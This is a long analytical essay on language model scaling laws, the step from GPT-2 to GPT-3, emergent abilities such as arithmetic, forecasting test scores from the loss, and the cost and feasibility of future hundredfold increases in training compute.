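*Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's paper on Gopher, plots loss on several kinds of text against model size for a similar series of models. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters the points lie close to a power law, but the 280-billion-parameter Gopher "noticeably deviates" from it. Gopher stayed on the trend for a collection of books and was far off it for a set of summaries. DeepMind's explanation was that either Gopher had trained too briefly or the power law stops holding at that size. The first explanation is probably right, because Gopher had processed only about one token per parameter. The same explanation would apply to GPT-3, which had processed 1.7 tokens per parameter.

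The smooth curve describes the loss, which is an average over all kinds of text and may hide what happens on a particular task. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse. Standard curves based on average loss predicted language models' accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 3.6 percentage points, even when given the correct future loss. A small neural network that used the probabilities of individual tokens and the language model's earlier scores had an average error of 2.0 points. A forecaster in 2020 who knew GPT-3's loss exactly would still have had to guess much of what it could do, though this doesn't settle whether the gain in ability was sudden.

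Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain why benchmark scores rise with model size. Because of a bug, OpenAI left some test questions in the training data. When Brown and colleagues dropped every question that might have leaked, most scores hardly changed. They also saw no larger shifts for the big models than for small ones, which are less able to memorize.

Finally, the series measures what size bought under the new recipe, not what the new recipe bought at GPT-2's size.

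### Transformers against LSTMs

The clear change in returns came earlier, in 2017, with the transformer. Before that, the usual network for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running summary of fixed size. A transformer can instead use attention to access any earlier token in the context window directly.

Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with the same context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the beginning of a passage as well as transformers of the same size, but they fell behind on later tokens. This matters particularly for few-shot use, because a model can follow the examples in a long prompt only if it can still use them when it reaches the end.

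In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared the returns to scale of transformers and LSTMs. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on web text, tuning the learning rate separately for each type. They then subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the loss that no model can remove, from every measured loss and fitted a power law to the remainder.

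| Network | Exponent | Cut in the removable loss from 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 27% |
| Transformer with 2017-style components | 0.089 | 34% |
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 35% |

The transformer has a steeper curve than the LSTM, so its advantage grows with compute. At a removable loss of 3.4, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the modern transformer. Reaching 2.5 takes the transformer about 27 times as much compute as reaching 3.4, and at that lower loss the LSTM needed 29 times as much as the transformer. The researchers extrapolated an advantage of about 77-fold for a typical notable model of 2017.

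Later refinements of the transformer had much less effect. For the middle row of the table, the researchers replaced four modern components with older ones, and the exponent hardly changed. Most of the individual changes they tested saved less than half of the compute, and about the same share at every scale. The small differences between GPT-2's architecture and GPT-3's are of this kind, so there is little reason to think they changed the exponent.

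The size of the transformer's advantage is much less certain than its direction. Gundlach and colleagues ran their final experiments on eight V100s over three days, then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, they estimate that all the improvements they studied together made training 3,360 times as efficient as with an LSTM. If the gap between the two exponents were a quarter smaller or larger, the estimate would range from 485 to about 36,000. They also found little earlier work on how LSTMs scale, and more careful tuning might make the LSTM's curve steeper. But Kaplan and colleagues had found the same weakness in LSTMs with a different setup.

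### A technique whose value grows with spending

GPT-1 and GPT-2 were already transformers, so the switch from LSTMs can't explain the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-3. But it does make the effects of spending and technique harder to separate.

If a technique multiplies the value of compute by the same number at every scale, we can separate its contribution from compute's by dividing, but the transformer's multiplier changes with scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that economists usually estimate algorithmic progress as the gain in capability that more compute doesn't explain, which treats algorithms as a fixed multiplier. The paper argues that this assumption is wrong because most algorithmic progress so far has favored large scales. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone has enough compute to benefit from it.

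GPT-3 used 163 times as much compute as GPT-2. If the exponents in the MIT study hold far beyond its experiments, a developer of LSTMs would have had to increase compute about 1,200-fold to get the same proportional cut in removable loss. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM would therefore have grown about sevenfold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, without any improvement to the transformer.

Whether that is a change in returns depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues show this with a hypothetical series of ever larger transformers that all use the same technique. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with ordinary transformers.

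The transformer is the right baseline for GPT-3, because OpenAI would have used it anyway. Relative to that baseline, OpenAI kept the same technique and moved further along its scaling curve. But the transformer's invention in 2017 is a large part of why the larger training run was worth the money. The LSTM's scaling curve is flatter, so the same $5 million would have bought a much smaller improvement.

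A technique with a steeper scaling curve may look only slightly better in small experiments, or even worse, and its advantage becomes obvious only in larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such techniques harder to discover as well as less useful.

### DeepMind's revision of the law

DeepMind's 2022 law, which came with the Chinchilla model, divides the loss into three parts:

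loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The first part of the loss is a floor that no model can get below, the second is due to the model's limited size, and the third is due to the limited amount of training text. When a developer divides compute optimally between N and D, the loss above the floor falls as compute to the power −0.154.

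Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 applies to the whole loss, while DeepMind's applies only to the part above 1.69, so DeepMind's being three times as large does not mean that returns were three times as high as Kaplan and colleagues had thought. Under the older law, an increase from GPT-2's compute to GPT-3's would lower the whole loss by 22%, compared with 14% under DeepMind's. The exponent also depends on the training text and how researchers cut it into tokens. Gundlach and colleagues also subtracted a floor from the loss and got an exponent of only 0.093.

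The important revision was to how model size and text should grow. These are the two recommendations for a hundredfold increase in compute:

| | Increase in parameters | Increase in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 29-fold | 3.5-fold |
| DeepMind | about 10-fold | about 10-fold |

According to later research that Gundlach and colleagues cite, Kaplan and colleagues got the wrong exponents for several reasons, all connected with their small models. One was that they left embeddings out of their parameter counts. The vocabulary embeddings make up about 39 million of the 125 million parameters in the smallest of the eight GPT-3 models, but less than half a percent of the parameters in GPT-3 itself. Leaving them out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute than it does. Another reason was the warm-up, an initial period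 of training at a reduced learning rate. Kaplan and colleagues kept it at 3,000 steps for every model, which takes up a larger share of a short run.

The revision also removes the contradiction near 10,000 petaflop/s-days, which arose because the recommended amount of text grew too slowly. Under DeepMind's law, the text grows as fast as the model. A commenter on *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* recalls that people discussed this soon after the Chinchilla paper, along with how differently the new law extrapolates. So the point where Kaplan and colleagues expected their law to fail resulted mostly from their own recommendation, and there was no natural limit just beyond GPT-3.

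### Does the revision change the verdict on GPT-3?

The older recommendation implied that OpenAI should have used GPT-3's compute to train a model of about 510 billion parameters on only 100 billion tokens. OpenAI instead trained a model a third of that size on three times as much text. The formula in Gundlach and colleagues' study implies that following the recommendation exactly would have wasted about 90% of the compute, while OpenAI's choice wasted about two thirds.

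GPT-3 could waste much of its compute and still lie close to the power law for two reasons. First, the line runs through the best of the models that OpenAI trained. None of them was a medium-sized model trained on over a trillion tokens, so the graph could not show that such a model would do better. Second, the curve is flat. DeepMind's formula gives a loss of 2.00 for GPT-3, and 1.95 for a model trained with the same compute and the best balance of model size and training text. This difference of 2.5% would fit the "slight" departure that Brown and colleagues reported, but with the best balance, a loss of 2.00 would take only a third of GPT-3's compute.

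GPT-2 was probably much better balanced than GPT-3. Epoch AI's compute estimate implies that it processed about 140 tokens per parameter, which gives a loss of 2.28 under DeepMind's formula. A perfectly balanced model would have needed 92% of GPT-2's compute to match that loss, but only a third of GPT-3's compute to match GPT-3's. If we count only the compute these balanced models would have needed, the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3 shrinks from 163-fold to about 60-fold.

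The 60-fold figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes fresh text and GPT-2 trained on the same 40 gigabytes many times. Models learn more from fresh text than from repeated text. Still, the revision doesn't support the idea that OpenAI got more out of each operation with GPT-3 than with GPT-2. If anything, OpenAI got less and made up for it by spending far more. Developers learned of the better balance almost two years after GPT-3, so it can't explain what GPT-3 could do in 2020.

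## Does a smooth curve make the gain in ability gradual?

GPT-3's loss followed the expected curve, but some of its abilities still appeared suddenly. This can happen because the loss averages over everything a model predicts, and because OpenAI increased compute so much at once that it skipped the model sizes at which an ability is only partly developed.

The argument that GPT-3 was no discontinuity because its loss was on trend has four premises:

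1. GPT-3's loss matched the scaling law for its compute.
2. GPT-3 reached that loss at about the time that earlier progress would suggest.
3. Abilities improve steadily as the loss falls.
4. Developers increase compute in steps small enough for people to watch an ability improve.

OpenAI's experiment with eight models is good evidence for the match with the scaling law. But a scaling law doesn't predict dates or abilities, so the other premises need separate evidence.

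### Was the loss ahead of schedule?

The essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a November 2021 online debate about how suddenly AI would advance, in which Matthew Barnett pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity on the Penn Treebank. From his chart of past scores, he estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's score one or two years later. He called that a discontinuity, though not a shocking one.

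Barnett estimates that this is a discontinuity of one to two years on AI Impacts' measure, far short of the ten-year threshold. GPT-3's score came 15 months after GPT-2's, so the estimate implies an improvement of that size would normally take 27 to 39 months.

GPT-3's compute was only one month ahead of the trend for all language models and 11 months ahead of the trend for OpenAI's own. If its score was further ahead than its compute, returns may have improved slightly. But Barnett read his estimate off a chart, and Brown and colleagues list GPT-2's score as the previous best by any model without training on that dataset, even though Nvidia, Google and Microsoft had since built larger models. Some of GPT-3's lead may exist only because nobody had published scores for those models under the same conditions.

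Barnett thought OpenAI had moved about two years ahead by seizing an opportunity to put far more compute into language models than anyone else. That would make GPT-3 a jump in training investment. He had first credited OpenAI's marketing for the attention GPT-3 received, but he withdrew the word "marketing" after Gwern objected that OpenAI had only posted a paper and hadn't even tweeted about it.

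Forecasts from the time don't settle whether GPT-3 was early. According to another comment in the debate, users of the forecasting website Metaculus had expected a large increase in parameter counts in early 2020, but the site's only relevant question about Penn Treebank scores was for 2019 and had flawed terms.

### What the score leaves out

Gwern replied that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score, because no one can tell from the score which abilities a model will have. In his example, which expresses the loss in bits per character, a model at 0.95 is a toy and one at 0.90 is largely useless, but nothing about a score of 0.80 makes it obvious that the model will be useful. His numbers are close to the real ones. At about 5.5 characters per word, including the space, GPT-2's perplexity converts to 0.94 bits per character and GPT-3's to 0.79.

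He listed questions that nobody could answer by extending the line: at what score a model could break into computers, at what size it would start to learn from examples in its prompt, and how much customers would pay for a further improvement of 0.01.

Barnett answered that his point was only about predictability. He thought that competent observers extrapolating from charts in 2018 would have expected a model with roughly GPT-3's measured performance within about two years of its actual date. Gwern asked whether anyone in 2018 had predicted that models somewhat larger than GPT-2 would learn from a few examples. Barnett knew of nobody, and said that this was a different and far more specific question. That is true, but it also means his claim covers only measured performance.

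Gwern also argued that the trend's continuation was itself surprising. Many researchers had expected larger models to stop improving, and he wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that he himself had expected the curves to start bending by 100 billion parameters. He sees progress as a stack of S-curves, each of which rises quickly for a while and then levels off, so the overall trend continues only if someone finds the next S-curve in time.

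This is a good reason to find GPT-3 important, but not to call it a discontinuity. People who learn that a trend has continued may have to change their expectations a great deal, even though the trend has not sped up. As a reply in the debate pointed out, a trend that holds when skeptics expected it to break is evidence for extrapolating trends.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects AI to become vastly more capable with little warning, agreed with Gwern. Paul Christiano defended the gradual view. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

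Yudkowsky compared the gradualist argument to a shell game, in which gradualists point to a smooth trend in one quantity and then tell people to expect smoothness in another. He accepted that sudden abilities might correspond to fixed points on the smooth line. Someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could mark those points in advance, but we don't know where they are because we have only one history.

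Christiano's best answer was that he would happily make gradualist predictions about jobs, revenue or any existing benchmark. He said Yudkowsky should name better measures if he thought those were the wrong ones. Christiano also thought the spikes in ability that Gwern had described were basically artifacts of measurement.

It is fair to demand a measure, since nobody can check a claim about jumps in an unspecified quantity. Arithmetic provides one, because anyone can count correct sums. GPT-3's success rate on three-digit addition was far above the next smaller model's. Even a commenter who expected such cases to be rare named arithmetic as a possible exception.

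Another commenter compared the falling perplexity to Moore's law, the long trend toward cheaper transistors. Nobody could have used that trend to predict the iPhone, but it was a good reason to expect more inventions on that scale. Similarly, the loss curve in 2020 probably gave people reason to expect new abilities from larger models, though they couldn't have used it to predict which ones.

### Any important ability could jump

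A participant in the 2020 discussion about whether GPT-3 was a discontinuity had made a related argument. They thought it was a mistake to pick one measure and check whether GPT-3 was on trend, because a jump in any strategically important ability would matter. GPT-3 might be on trend in perplexity and still be a discontinuity in reasoning, common sense, writing or programming. Another participant, who had called GPT-3 an almost perfect example of continuous progress, agreed that their own argument didn't cover those abilities.

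The more abilities there are, the more likely it is that at least one jumps. If 20 abilities each have an independent 5% chance of jumping when a new model appears, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Real abilities tend to improve together, so the true figure would be lower.

The same calculation is a reason to be careful with hindsight, because anyone who searches enough tests after a model comes out will find a jump in one of them. The argument therefore works only for abilities that people identified as important beforehand, or that clearly matter for some other reason.

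The participant who raised this possibility thought GPT-3 probably wasn't a discontinuity in any strategically important ability, because it continued the trend of the earlier GPT models, including their trend in investment. The clearest jump on record fits this view, since it was in three-digit addition, which has no strategic importance when calculators can already do it.

### A large step across a smooth transition

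An ability can also seem to appear suddenly when the underlying curve is smooth. A participant in the 2021 debate explained GPT-3's arithmetic by arguing that performance on a task follows an S-curve, while developers increase model size in jumps, so one jump can take a model a long way up the curve.

Suppose that a model's success rate on some task is a logistic function of its compute:

success rate = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−4 × (log₁₀ C − m)))

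C is training compute, m is the value of log₁₀ C at which the model succeeds half the time, and 4 sets the steepness of the curve. A developer who starts with a tenth of the compute needed to reach the midpoint can pass it by increasing compute a hundredfold at once or fourfold several times.

| Compute, as a multiple of the first model's | Success rate with fourfold steps | Success rate with one hundredfold step |
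|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 4 | 17% | |
| 16 | 69% | |
| 64 | 96% | |
| 100 | | 98% |

Both columns use the same curve. With the hundredfold step, the public sees a model that almost always fails and then one that almost always succeeds. With fourfold steps, it also sees a model that succeeds one time in six and another that succeeds two times in three. The largest gain from one model to the next is still 52 percentage points with fourfold steps, and it would be 29 with twofold steps.

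Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, each fourfold increase in compute cuts the loss by about 7%. In the table, the first cut raises the success rate by 15 points, the next by 52 and the last by 27. So the premise that abilities improve steadily as the loss falls is false for this task, even though both curves are smooth.

Whether a hundredfold step looks like a breakthrough or a waste of money also depends on where it begins on the curve. A step that ended where the table starts would have raised the success rate from almost zero to 2%, and few people would have noticed.

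### How steep are real abilities?

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues collected several abrupt gains of this kind in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They compared the loss to a seasonal average and a particular ability to one day's weather, which varies much more. A single task is such a small part of what a language model predicts that performance on it can change quickly without visibly affecting the average loss.

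We can estimate how steep these gains were by fitting a logistic curve to each pair of neighboring models. The steepness is the change in ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) divided by the change in log₁₀ of model size, where p is the success rate. Compute is proportional to model size in the GPT-3 series, so these steepness values are comparable to the 4 in the example.

| Task | Model sizes (parameters) | Success rates | Steepness |
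|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, GPT-3 series | 6.7 billion and 13 billion | 12% and 56% | 7.8 |
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 series | 13 billion and 175 billion | 8% and 80% | 3.4 |
| Writing programs, Google models | 68 billion and 138 billion | 6% and 13% | 2.8 |

Three-digit addition is close to the invented example. On the curve through its two points, a 52-billion-parameter model would have solved about 40% of the problems, and the jump would have looked much less abrupt. The curve also puts the 2.7-billion-parameter model just under 1%, which agrees with Ganguli and colleagues' finding that all models below 6 billion parameters scored less than 1%. The results are consistent with a smooth transition but don't prove one, since a logistic curve can pass through any two such points.

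DeepMind's Gopher series has a similar gap. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and language understanding where guessing scores 25%, the models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% and the 280-billion-parameter Gopher scored 60%. The largest model was almost 40 times the size of the next one down, so ability could again have improved gradually between the two sizes.

The gain in two-digit addition is harder to explain by the size of the step alone. The success rate rose by 44 points when the model's size roughly doubled. On a curve that steep, a fourfold increase in size across the midpoint would take a model from 9% to 91%, so even developers who scale up fairly cautiously could be surprised.

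Some of this steepness may come from the scoring, as Christiano suspected, because a sum with one wrong digit counts as a failure. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. Success rates of 8% and 80% would then correspond to 43% and 93% per digit, a much gentler rise. But the model's usefulness still jumped for anyone who needs the whole sum to be right.

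Gwern's essay suggests instead that the model changes how it solves the problem. A small model can lower its loss by memorizing sums. With enough varied examples, memorization takes up too much of the model's capacity, and a general method for adding becomes the simpler way to predict the text. If training switches the model from memorization to the general method at a certain scale, the curve has a real threshold. The GPT-3 scores fit this explanation as well as they fit a steep but smooth curve.

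### Predicting test scores from the loss

A smooth loss curve would be much more informative if people could reliably translate loss into abilities. A first attempt in a 2020 post, collected with two follow-ups in Finnveden's *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2023), gave encouraging results. The post compared GPT-3's benchmark scores with its loss and found that most scores improved smoothly and at similar rates, with arithmetic among the exceptions. Finnveden's median guess was that scores would follow S-curves. He thought these curves were more likely to underestimate future performance than to overestimate it, because scores had so far risen almost in a straight line.

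Averages over many tasks are the easiest to predict. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* fitted S-curves to the results of smaller models and checked them against larger models held out of the fit. Overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks, were fairly predictable from compute.

Scores on individual tasks are much less orderly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, varied too much to show a pattern, showed no trend, or improved in a sudden breakthrough. A task counted as predictable only if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so an S-curve like the one in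 the example would have counted as a breakthrough. The 39% measures how often a simple extrapolation works, and a task can fail that test even if its curve has no break.

Experimental details can also change the result. Lourie and colleagues found that scores on Commonsense QA, a test of everyday knowledge, rose and fell as scale increased in one study but followed a clean trend in another. The studies used different model architectures, question formats and numbers of answer choices.

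A forecaster in 2020 would have had two further problems, because OpenAI had changed both the training data and the length of the prompts. According to *Capability Salience Vector* (2025), models trained with the same compute can perform differently on tasks if their training data differs, and most earlier formulas did not account for this. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) added prompt length to its formula and fitted it to versions of Llama 2 that could handle longer texts. The formula held across three orders of magnitude in training compute and four in prompt length.

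The neural network that Hu and colleagues trained to forecast scores on 66 tasks was more accurate than logistic curves fitted to the loss. Its uncertainty estimates were also realistic, with 80% intervals that contained 77.6% of the results. When the researchers withheld 13 of the tasks from training, the network still predicted scores on them better than logistic curves fitted to those same tasks.

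These forecasts were much easier than predicting GPT-3 from GPT-2. The network was given a model's scores from the first 20% of its training and predicted the rest. That spans at most a fivefold increase in compute, far less than the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3. The tests were also all classification tasks, in which a model chooses among given answers, and Hu and colleagues warn that tasks in which it writes its own may behave differently. A low average error can also hide a large miss on a single task. If the forecast missed a 50-point leap on one of the 66 tasks, the average error would rise by only 0.8 points.

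The logistic curves' error was about four times as large for other families of models as for new training runs of the kind they were fitted to. So as of late 2026, a smooth loss curve is still weak evidence about any particular ability, especially across a large step or a change of technique.

### How much warning people get

When developers take larger steps, people get less warning, even if the ability arrives no earlier. Suppose the largest training runs grow tenfold a year and performance follows the logistic curve above. Fourfold steps then come about seven months apart. People who notice a model succeeding 17% of the time have about seven months before the success rate reaches 69%, and more than a year before it reaches 96%.

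If a developer waits two years and then takes the hundredfold step, its compute is exactly on trend, and AI Impacts' formula would give a discontinuity of zero. But the last model anyone saw succeeded only 2% of the time, so the ability still arrives with little warning. If the developer takes the step after 15 months, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, the ability also arrives nine months early. A measure in years of progress captures the early arrival but not the loss of warning.

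Other developers' models can fill the gap only if someone gives them the right test. Before GPT-3, results on LAMBADA, a well-known benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage, seemed to suggest that the gains from scaling were running out. A doubling of model size had recently improved the record by only 1.5%, and some researchers concluded that adding orders of magnitude of hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 then raised the record from 68.0% to 76.2% without examples, and to 86.4% with examples that showed the model it should supply exactly one word.

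A model far smaller than GPT-3 would have been enough to discover this. With examples in the prompt, Brown and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 57.0% on LAMBADA. Their 2.7-billion-parameter model, less than twice the size of GPT-2, scored 78.1%, well above the old record. In this case people had missed a way of using language models, and smaller steps in compute would not have helped unless they had also tried it.

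According to *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), OpenAI appears to have discovered GPT-3's ability to learn practical tasks from a few examples only after training the model. Months after the public release, researchers found that GPT-3 could also reason through a problem in written steps. A model can therefore have an ability before anyone knows about it.

A developer can get some warning by first training a series of smaller models and testing them widely. The 13-billion-parameter model took about a fourteenth of GPT-3's compute and could already solve over half of two-digit additions, which hinted that a larger model might manage longer sums. Outsiders got no such warning, because they first saw the smaller model's results in the same paper as GPT-3's. A commenter in the 2020 discussion made the same point about ships, saying that progress that seemed steady to shipbuilders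 would not have seemed continuous to the Aztecs.

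## Could the step happen only once?

Training compute at the frontier is unlikely to grow a hundredfold again as fast as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A run 100 times the size of today's largest known run would cost more than OpenAI plans to spend on all its computing in 2026. But the largest runs have kept growing since GPT-3, four- or fivefold a year from roughly the level GPT-3 set.

"One-time" could mean two things. GPT-3 might have been an unrepeated step above the trend, as the *Great Eastern* was for ships. Later models would then fall well below a line that starts at GPT-3 and rises at the normal rate. Or GPT-3 might have marked the end of catch-up growth, after which language models could grow only as fast as the compute frontier.

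### The climb after GPT-3

In 2024 Epoch AI extended a trend line from GPT-3 to see whether it would have predicted later models. If training compute had grown fourfold a year, the largest training run would have reached about 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The table extends the same lines to two models from xAI.

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Line from GPT-3 at 4-fold a year | Line from GPT-3 at 5-fold a year |
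|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | 6 × 10²⁶ |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 1 × 10²⁷ |

All four models lie between the two lines. The first two are weak evidence, because Epoch AI fitted its growth rates to data that included them. A forecaster who knew only the models before GPT-3 would have had to choose between 3.2-fold growth, the rate for notable models, and 6.9-fold, the rate for frontier models. Those rates give a range of 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for March 2023. The two Grok models are a fairer test, because xAI released them after Epoch AI had settled on four- to fivefold growth.

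The trend has not changed much since. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total. Later developers therefore went well beyond GPT-3's scale.

The pace of growth leading up to GPT-3 was harder to repeat. OpenAI increased training compute 163-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-3, or 53-fold a year. It then took 34 months to increase it another 68-fold for GPT-4, or 4.5-fold a year. This fits the slowdown around mid-2020, when language models caught up with the frontier, which they could do only once.

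A newcomer can still catch up, though. Estimates from Epoch AI imply that xAI used 15 times as much compute for Grok-3 as for Grok-2, which it had released only six months earlier. Grok-3 also used about nine times as much as Gemini Ultra, the largest earlier model on the list, which is almost exactly GPT-3's lead over T5. At fivefold growth a year, a ninefold increase should take 16 or 17 months. This one took 14, so Grok-3 was about two months early. Like GPT-3, it was a huge step for its developer but close to the trend for the whole field.

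Spending has been the main source of growth in training compute throughout. Training costs have risen 3.5-fold a year, which accounts for 78% of the fivefold annual growth in compute on a logarithmic scale. Better chips can explain the rest, since their performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023. Spending accounted for 95% of the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

### What another hundredfold step would take

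Grok 4 is the largest training run known to Epoch AI, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A run 100 times as large would need 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, the industry's standard chip for comparison, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed. At 40% utilization, the run would take 5.3 million H100s nine months. At $2 per chip-hour, a typical rental price, it would cost about $70 billion.

GPT-3's final run cost about half a percent of Microsoft's $1 billion investment in OpenAI. OpenAI has committed to spend roughly $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, and the $70 billion run would cost 1.4 times that. No AI company can treat that as a small part of its budget, so the large surplus of available money over training costs that made GPT-3 possible is largely gone.

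Companies can borrow, however. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program when its revenue was running below $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind that program. In the largest deal, investors agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stopped paying. Investors accepted the risk on Anthropic alone for the other $4.5 billion, at 8.5% interest instead of the 5.75% paid on most of the backed debt. The analysis concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth.

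Even with enough money, a data center with a gigawatt of power, about as much as a million American homes use, takes around two years to build. OpenAI published GPT-3 only ten months after agreeing to build computing systems with Microsoft. The largest known data center today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, and the hypothetical run would need three and a half times that. Power supply doesn't rule out such a run by 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* calculates that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts, which companies were already discussing, could support runs of 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

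Chip production is growing more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year, and training runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each year, which together allow growth of 3.5-fold a year. To grow fivefold a year, the largest runs must also use a share of the world's chips that grows by about 43% a year, doubling roughly every two years. That share can still grow, because most AI computing power probably does not belong to the leading AI developers, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, but it can't keep doubling. Producing chips much faster would require dramatic changes in the economy, since companies already invest close to $1 trillion a year in AI infrastructure.

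The length of a run has a limit for a different reason. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. By starting later, it loses training time but can use better chips and algorithms. If these together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective compute of a run of length L is proportional to:

L × e^(−g × L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chips 1.35 times as cost-effective. Then g is ln(3 × 1.35), or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or about eight and a half months. On current trends, the largest runs will reach this limit around 2027. Developers would then need more chips to make up for the lost growth. Without them, fivefold growth would fall to about 3.6-fold, or closer to threefold if longer runs account for a third of past growth, as Epoch AI estimates.

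Even with all these constraints, a run 100 times the size of Grok 4 could happen before the end of the decade. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to have capacity for over 225 runs of GPT-4's size each month by the end of 2027. The whole site would need 10 or 11 months for the 5 × 10²⁸ operations in such a run, which would then finish in late 2028. If training compute grew fivefold a year, it would reach 100 times Grok 4's in the middle of 2028. The step could therefore come close to that date, but it would take more than three years instead of 15 months.

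### The trillion-dollar secret project

In the 2020 discussion of *A prior for technological discontinuities*, one participant complained that a well-known forecast of AI progress assumed investment would not jump, without checking whether anyone was running a secret Manhattan Project. A government might spend far more than a company, and another participant later used this possibility to argue that investment could not jump very far.

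The reply estimated that a secret American project that had run for five years would cost about $1 trillion, 10,000 times the roughly $100 million cost of existing projects. "AI and Compute" reported that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. At that rate, a 10,000-fold increase would take 13.3 doublings, or 45 months. Even this extreme project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, far below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

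That estimate was probably too low. The 3.4-month doubling had already ended for the largest systems, and at fivefold growth a year, a factor of 10,000 takes 5.7 years. The $100 million baseline was also high for 2020, when GPT-3's final run cost about $5 million. Starting from $5 million, the lead becomes 7.6 years, which is still less than ten, so the conclusion holds, though without much margin.

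Repeating the calculation for 2026 requires care because one training run is now a small part of what a company spends on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024. GPT-4.5, one of the models it developed that year, is estimated to have used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million for the final training run, or 8% of the total. Much of the rest presumably went to experiments, unreleased models and other training runs.

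A trillion dollars over five years is $200 billion a year. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. *Data Insights* puts the growth of compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI.

Suppose the secret project spent a tenth of its budget, $100 billion, on a single training run. Grok 4 cost about $500 million to train. AI Impacts' formula, used for the lead below, also subtracts the 1.4 years since Grok 4's release.

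| Comparison | Ordinary spending | Secret project | Multiple | Growth of ordinary spending | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All compute, Anthropic | $40 billion a year | $200 billion a year | 5 | 4-fold a year | 1.2 years |
| All compute, OpenAI | $50 billion a year | $200 billion a year | 4 | 3-fold a year | 1.3 years |
| One training run, Grok 4 | $500 million | $100 billion | 200 | 3.5-fold a year | 2.8 years |

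Comparing the full trillion with the cost of Grok 4 would give a lead of 4.7 years, but the trillion is for a whole program and Grok 4 was a single training run.

Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?* reaches a similar answer by a different method. At its Apollo-era peak, NASA received about 0.8% of American GDP, a share equal to $244 billion a year today. Three years of investment at that level would pay for a 100-day training run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, almost 6,000 times GPT-4's compute. That run would come about two years ahead of schedule.

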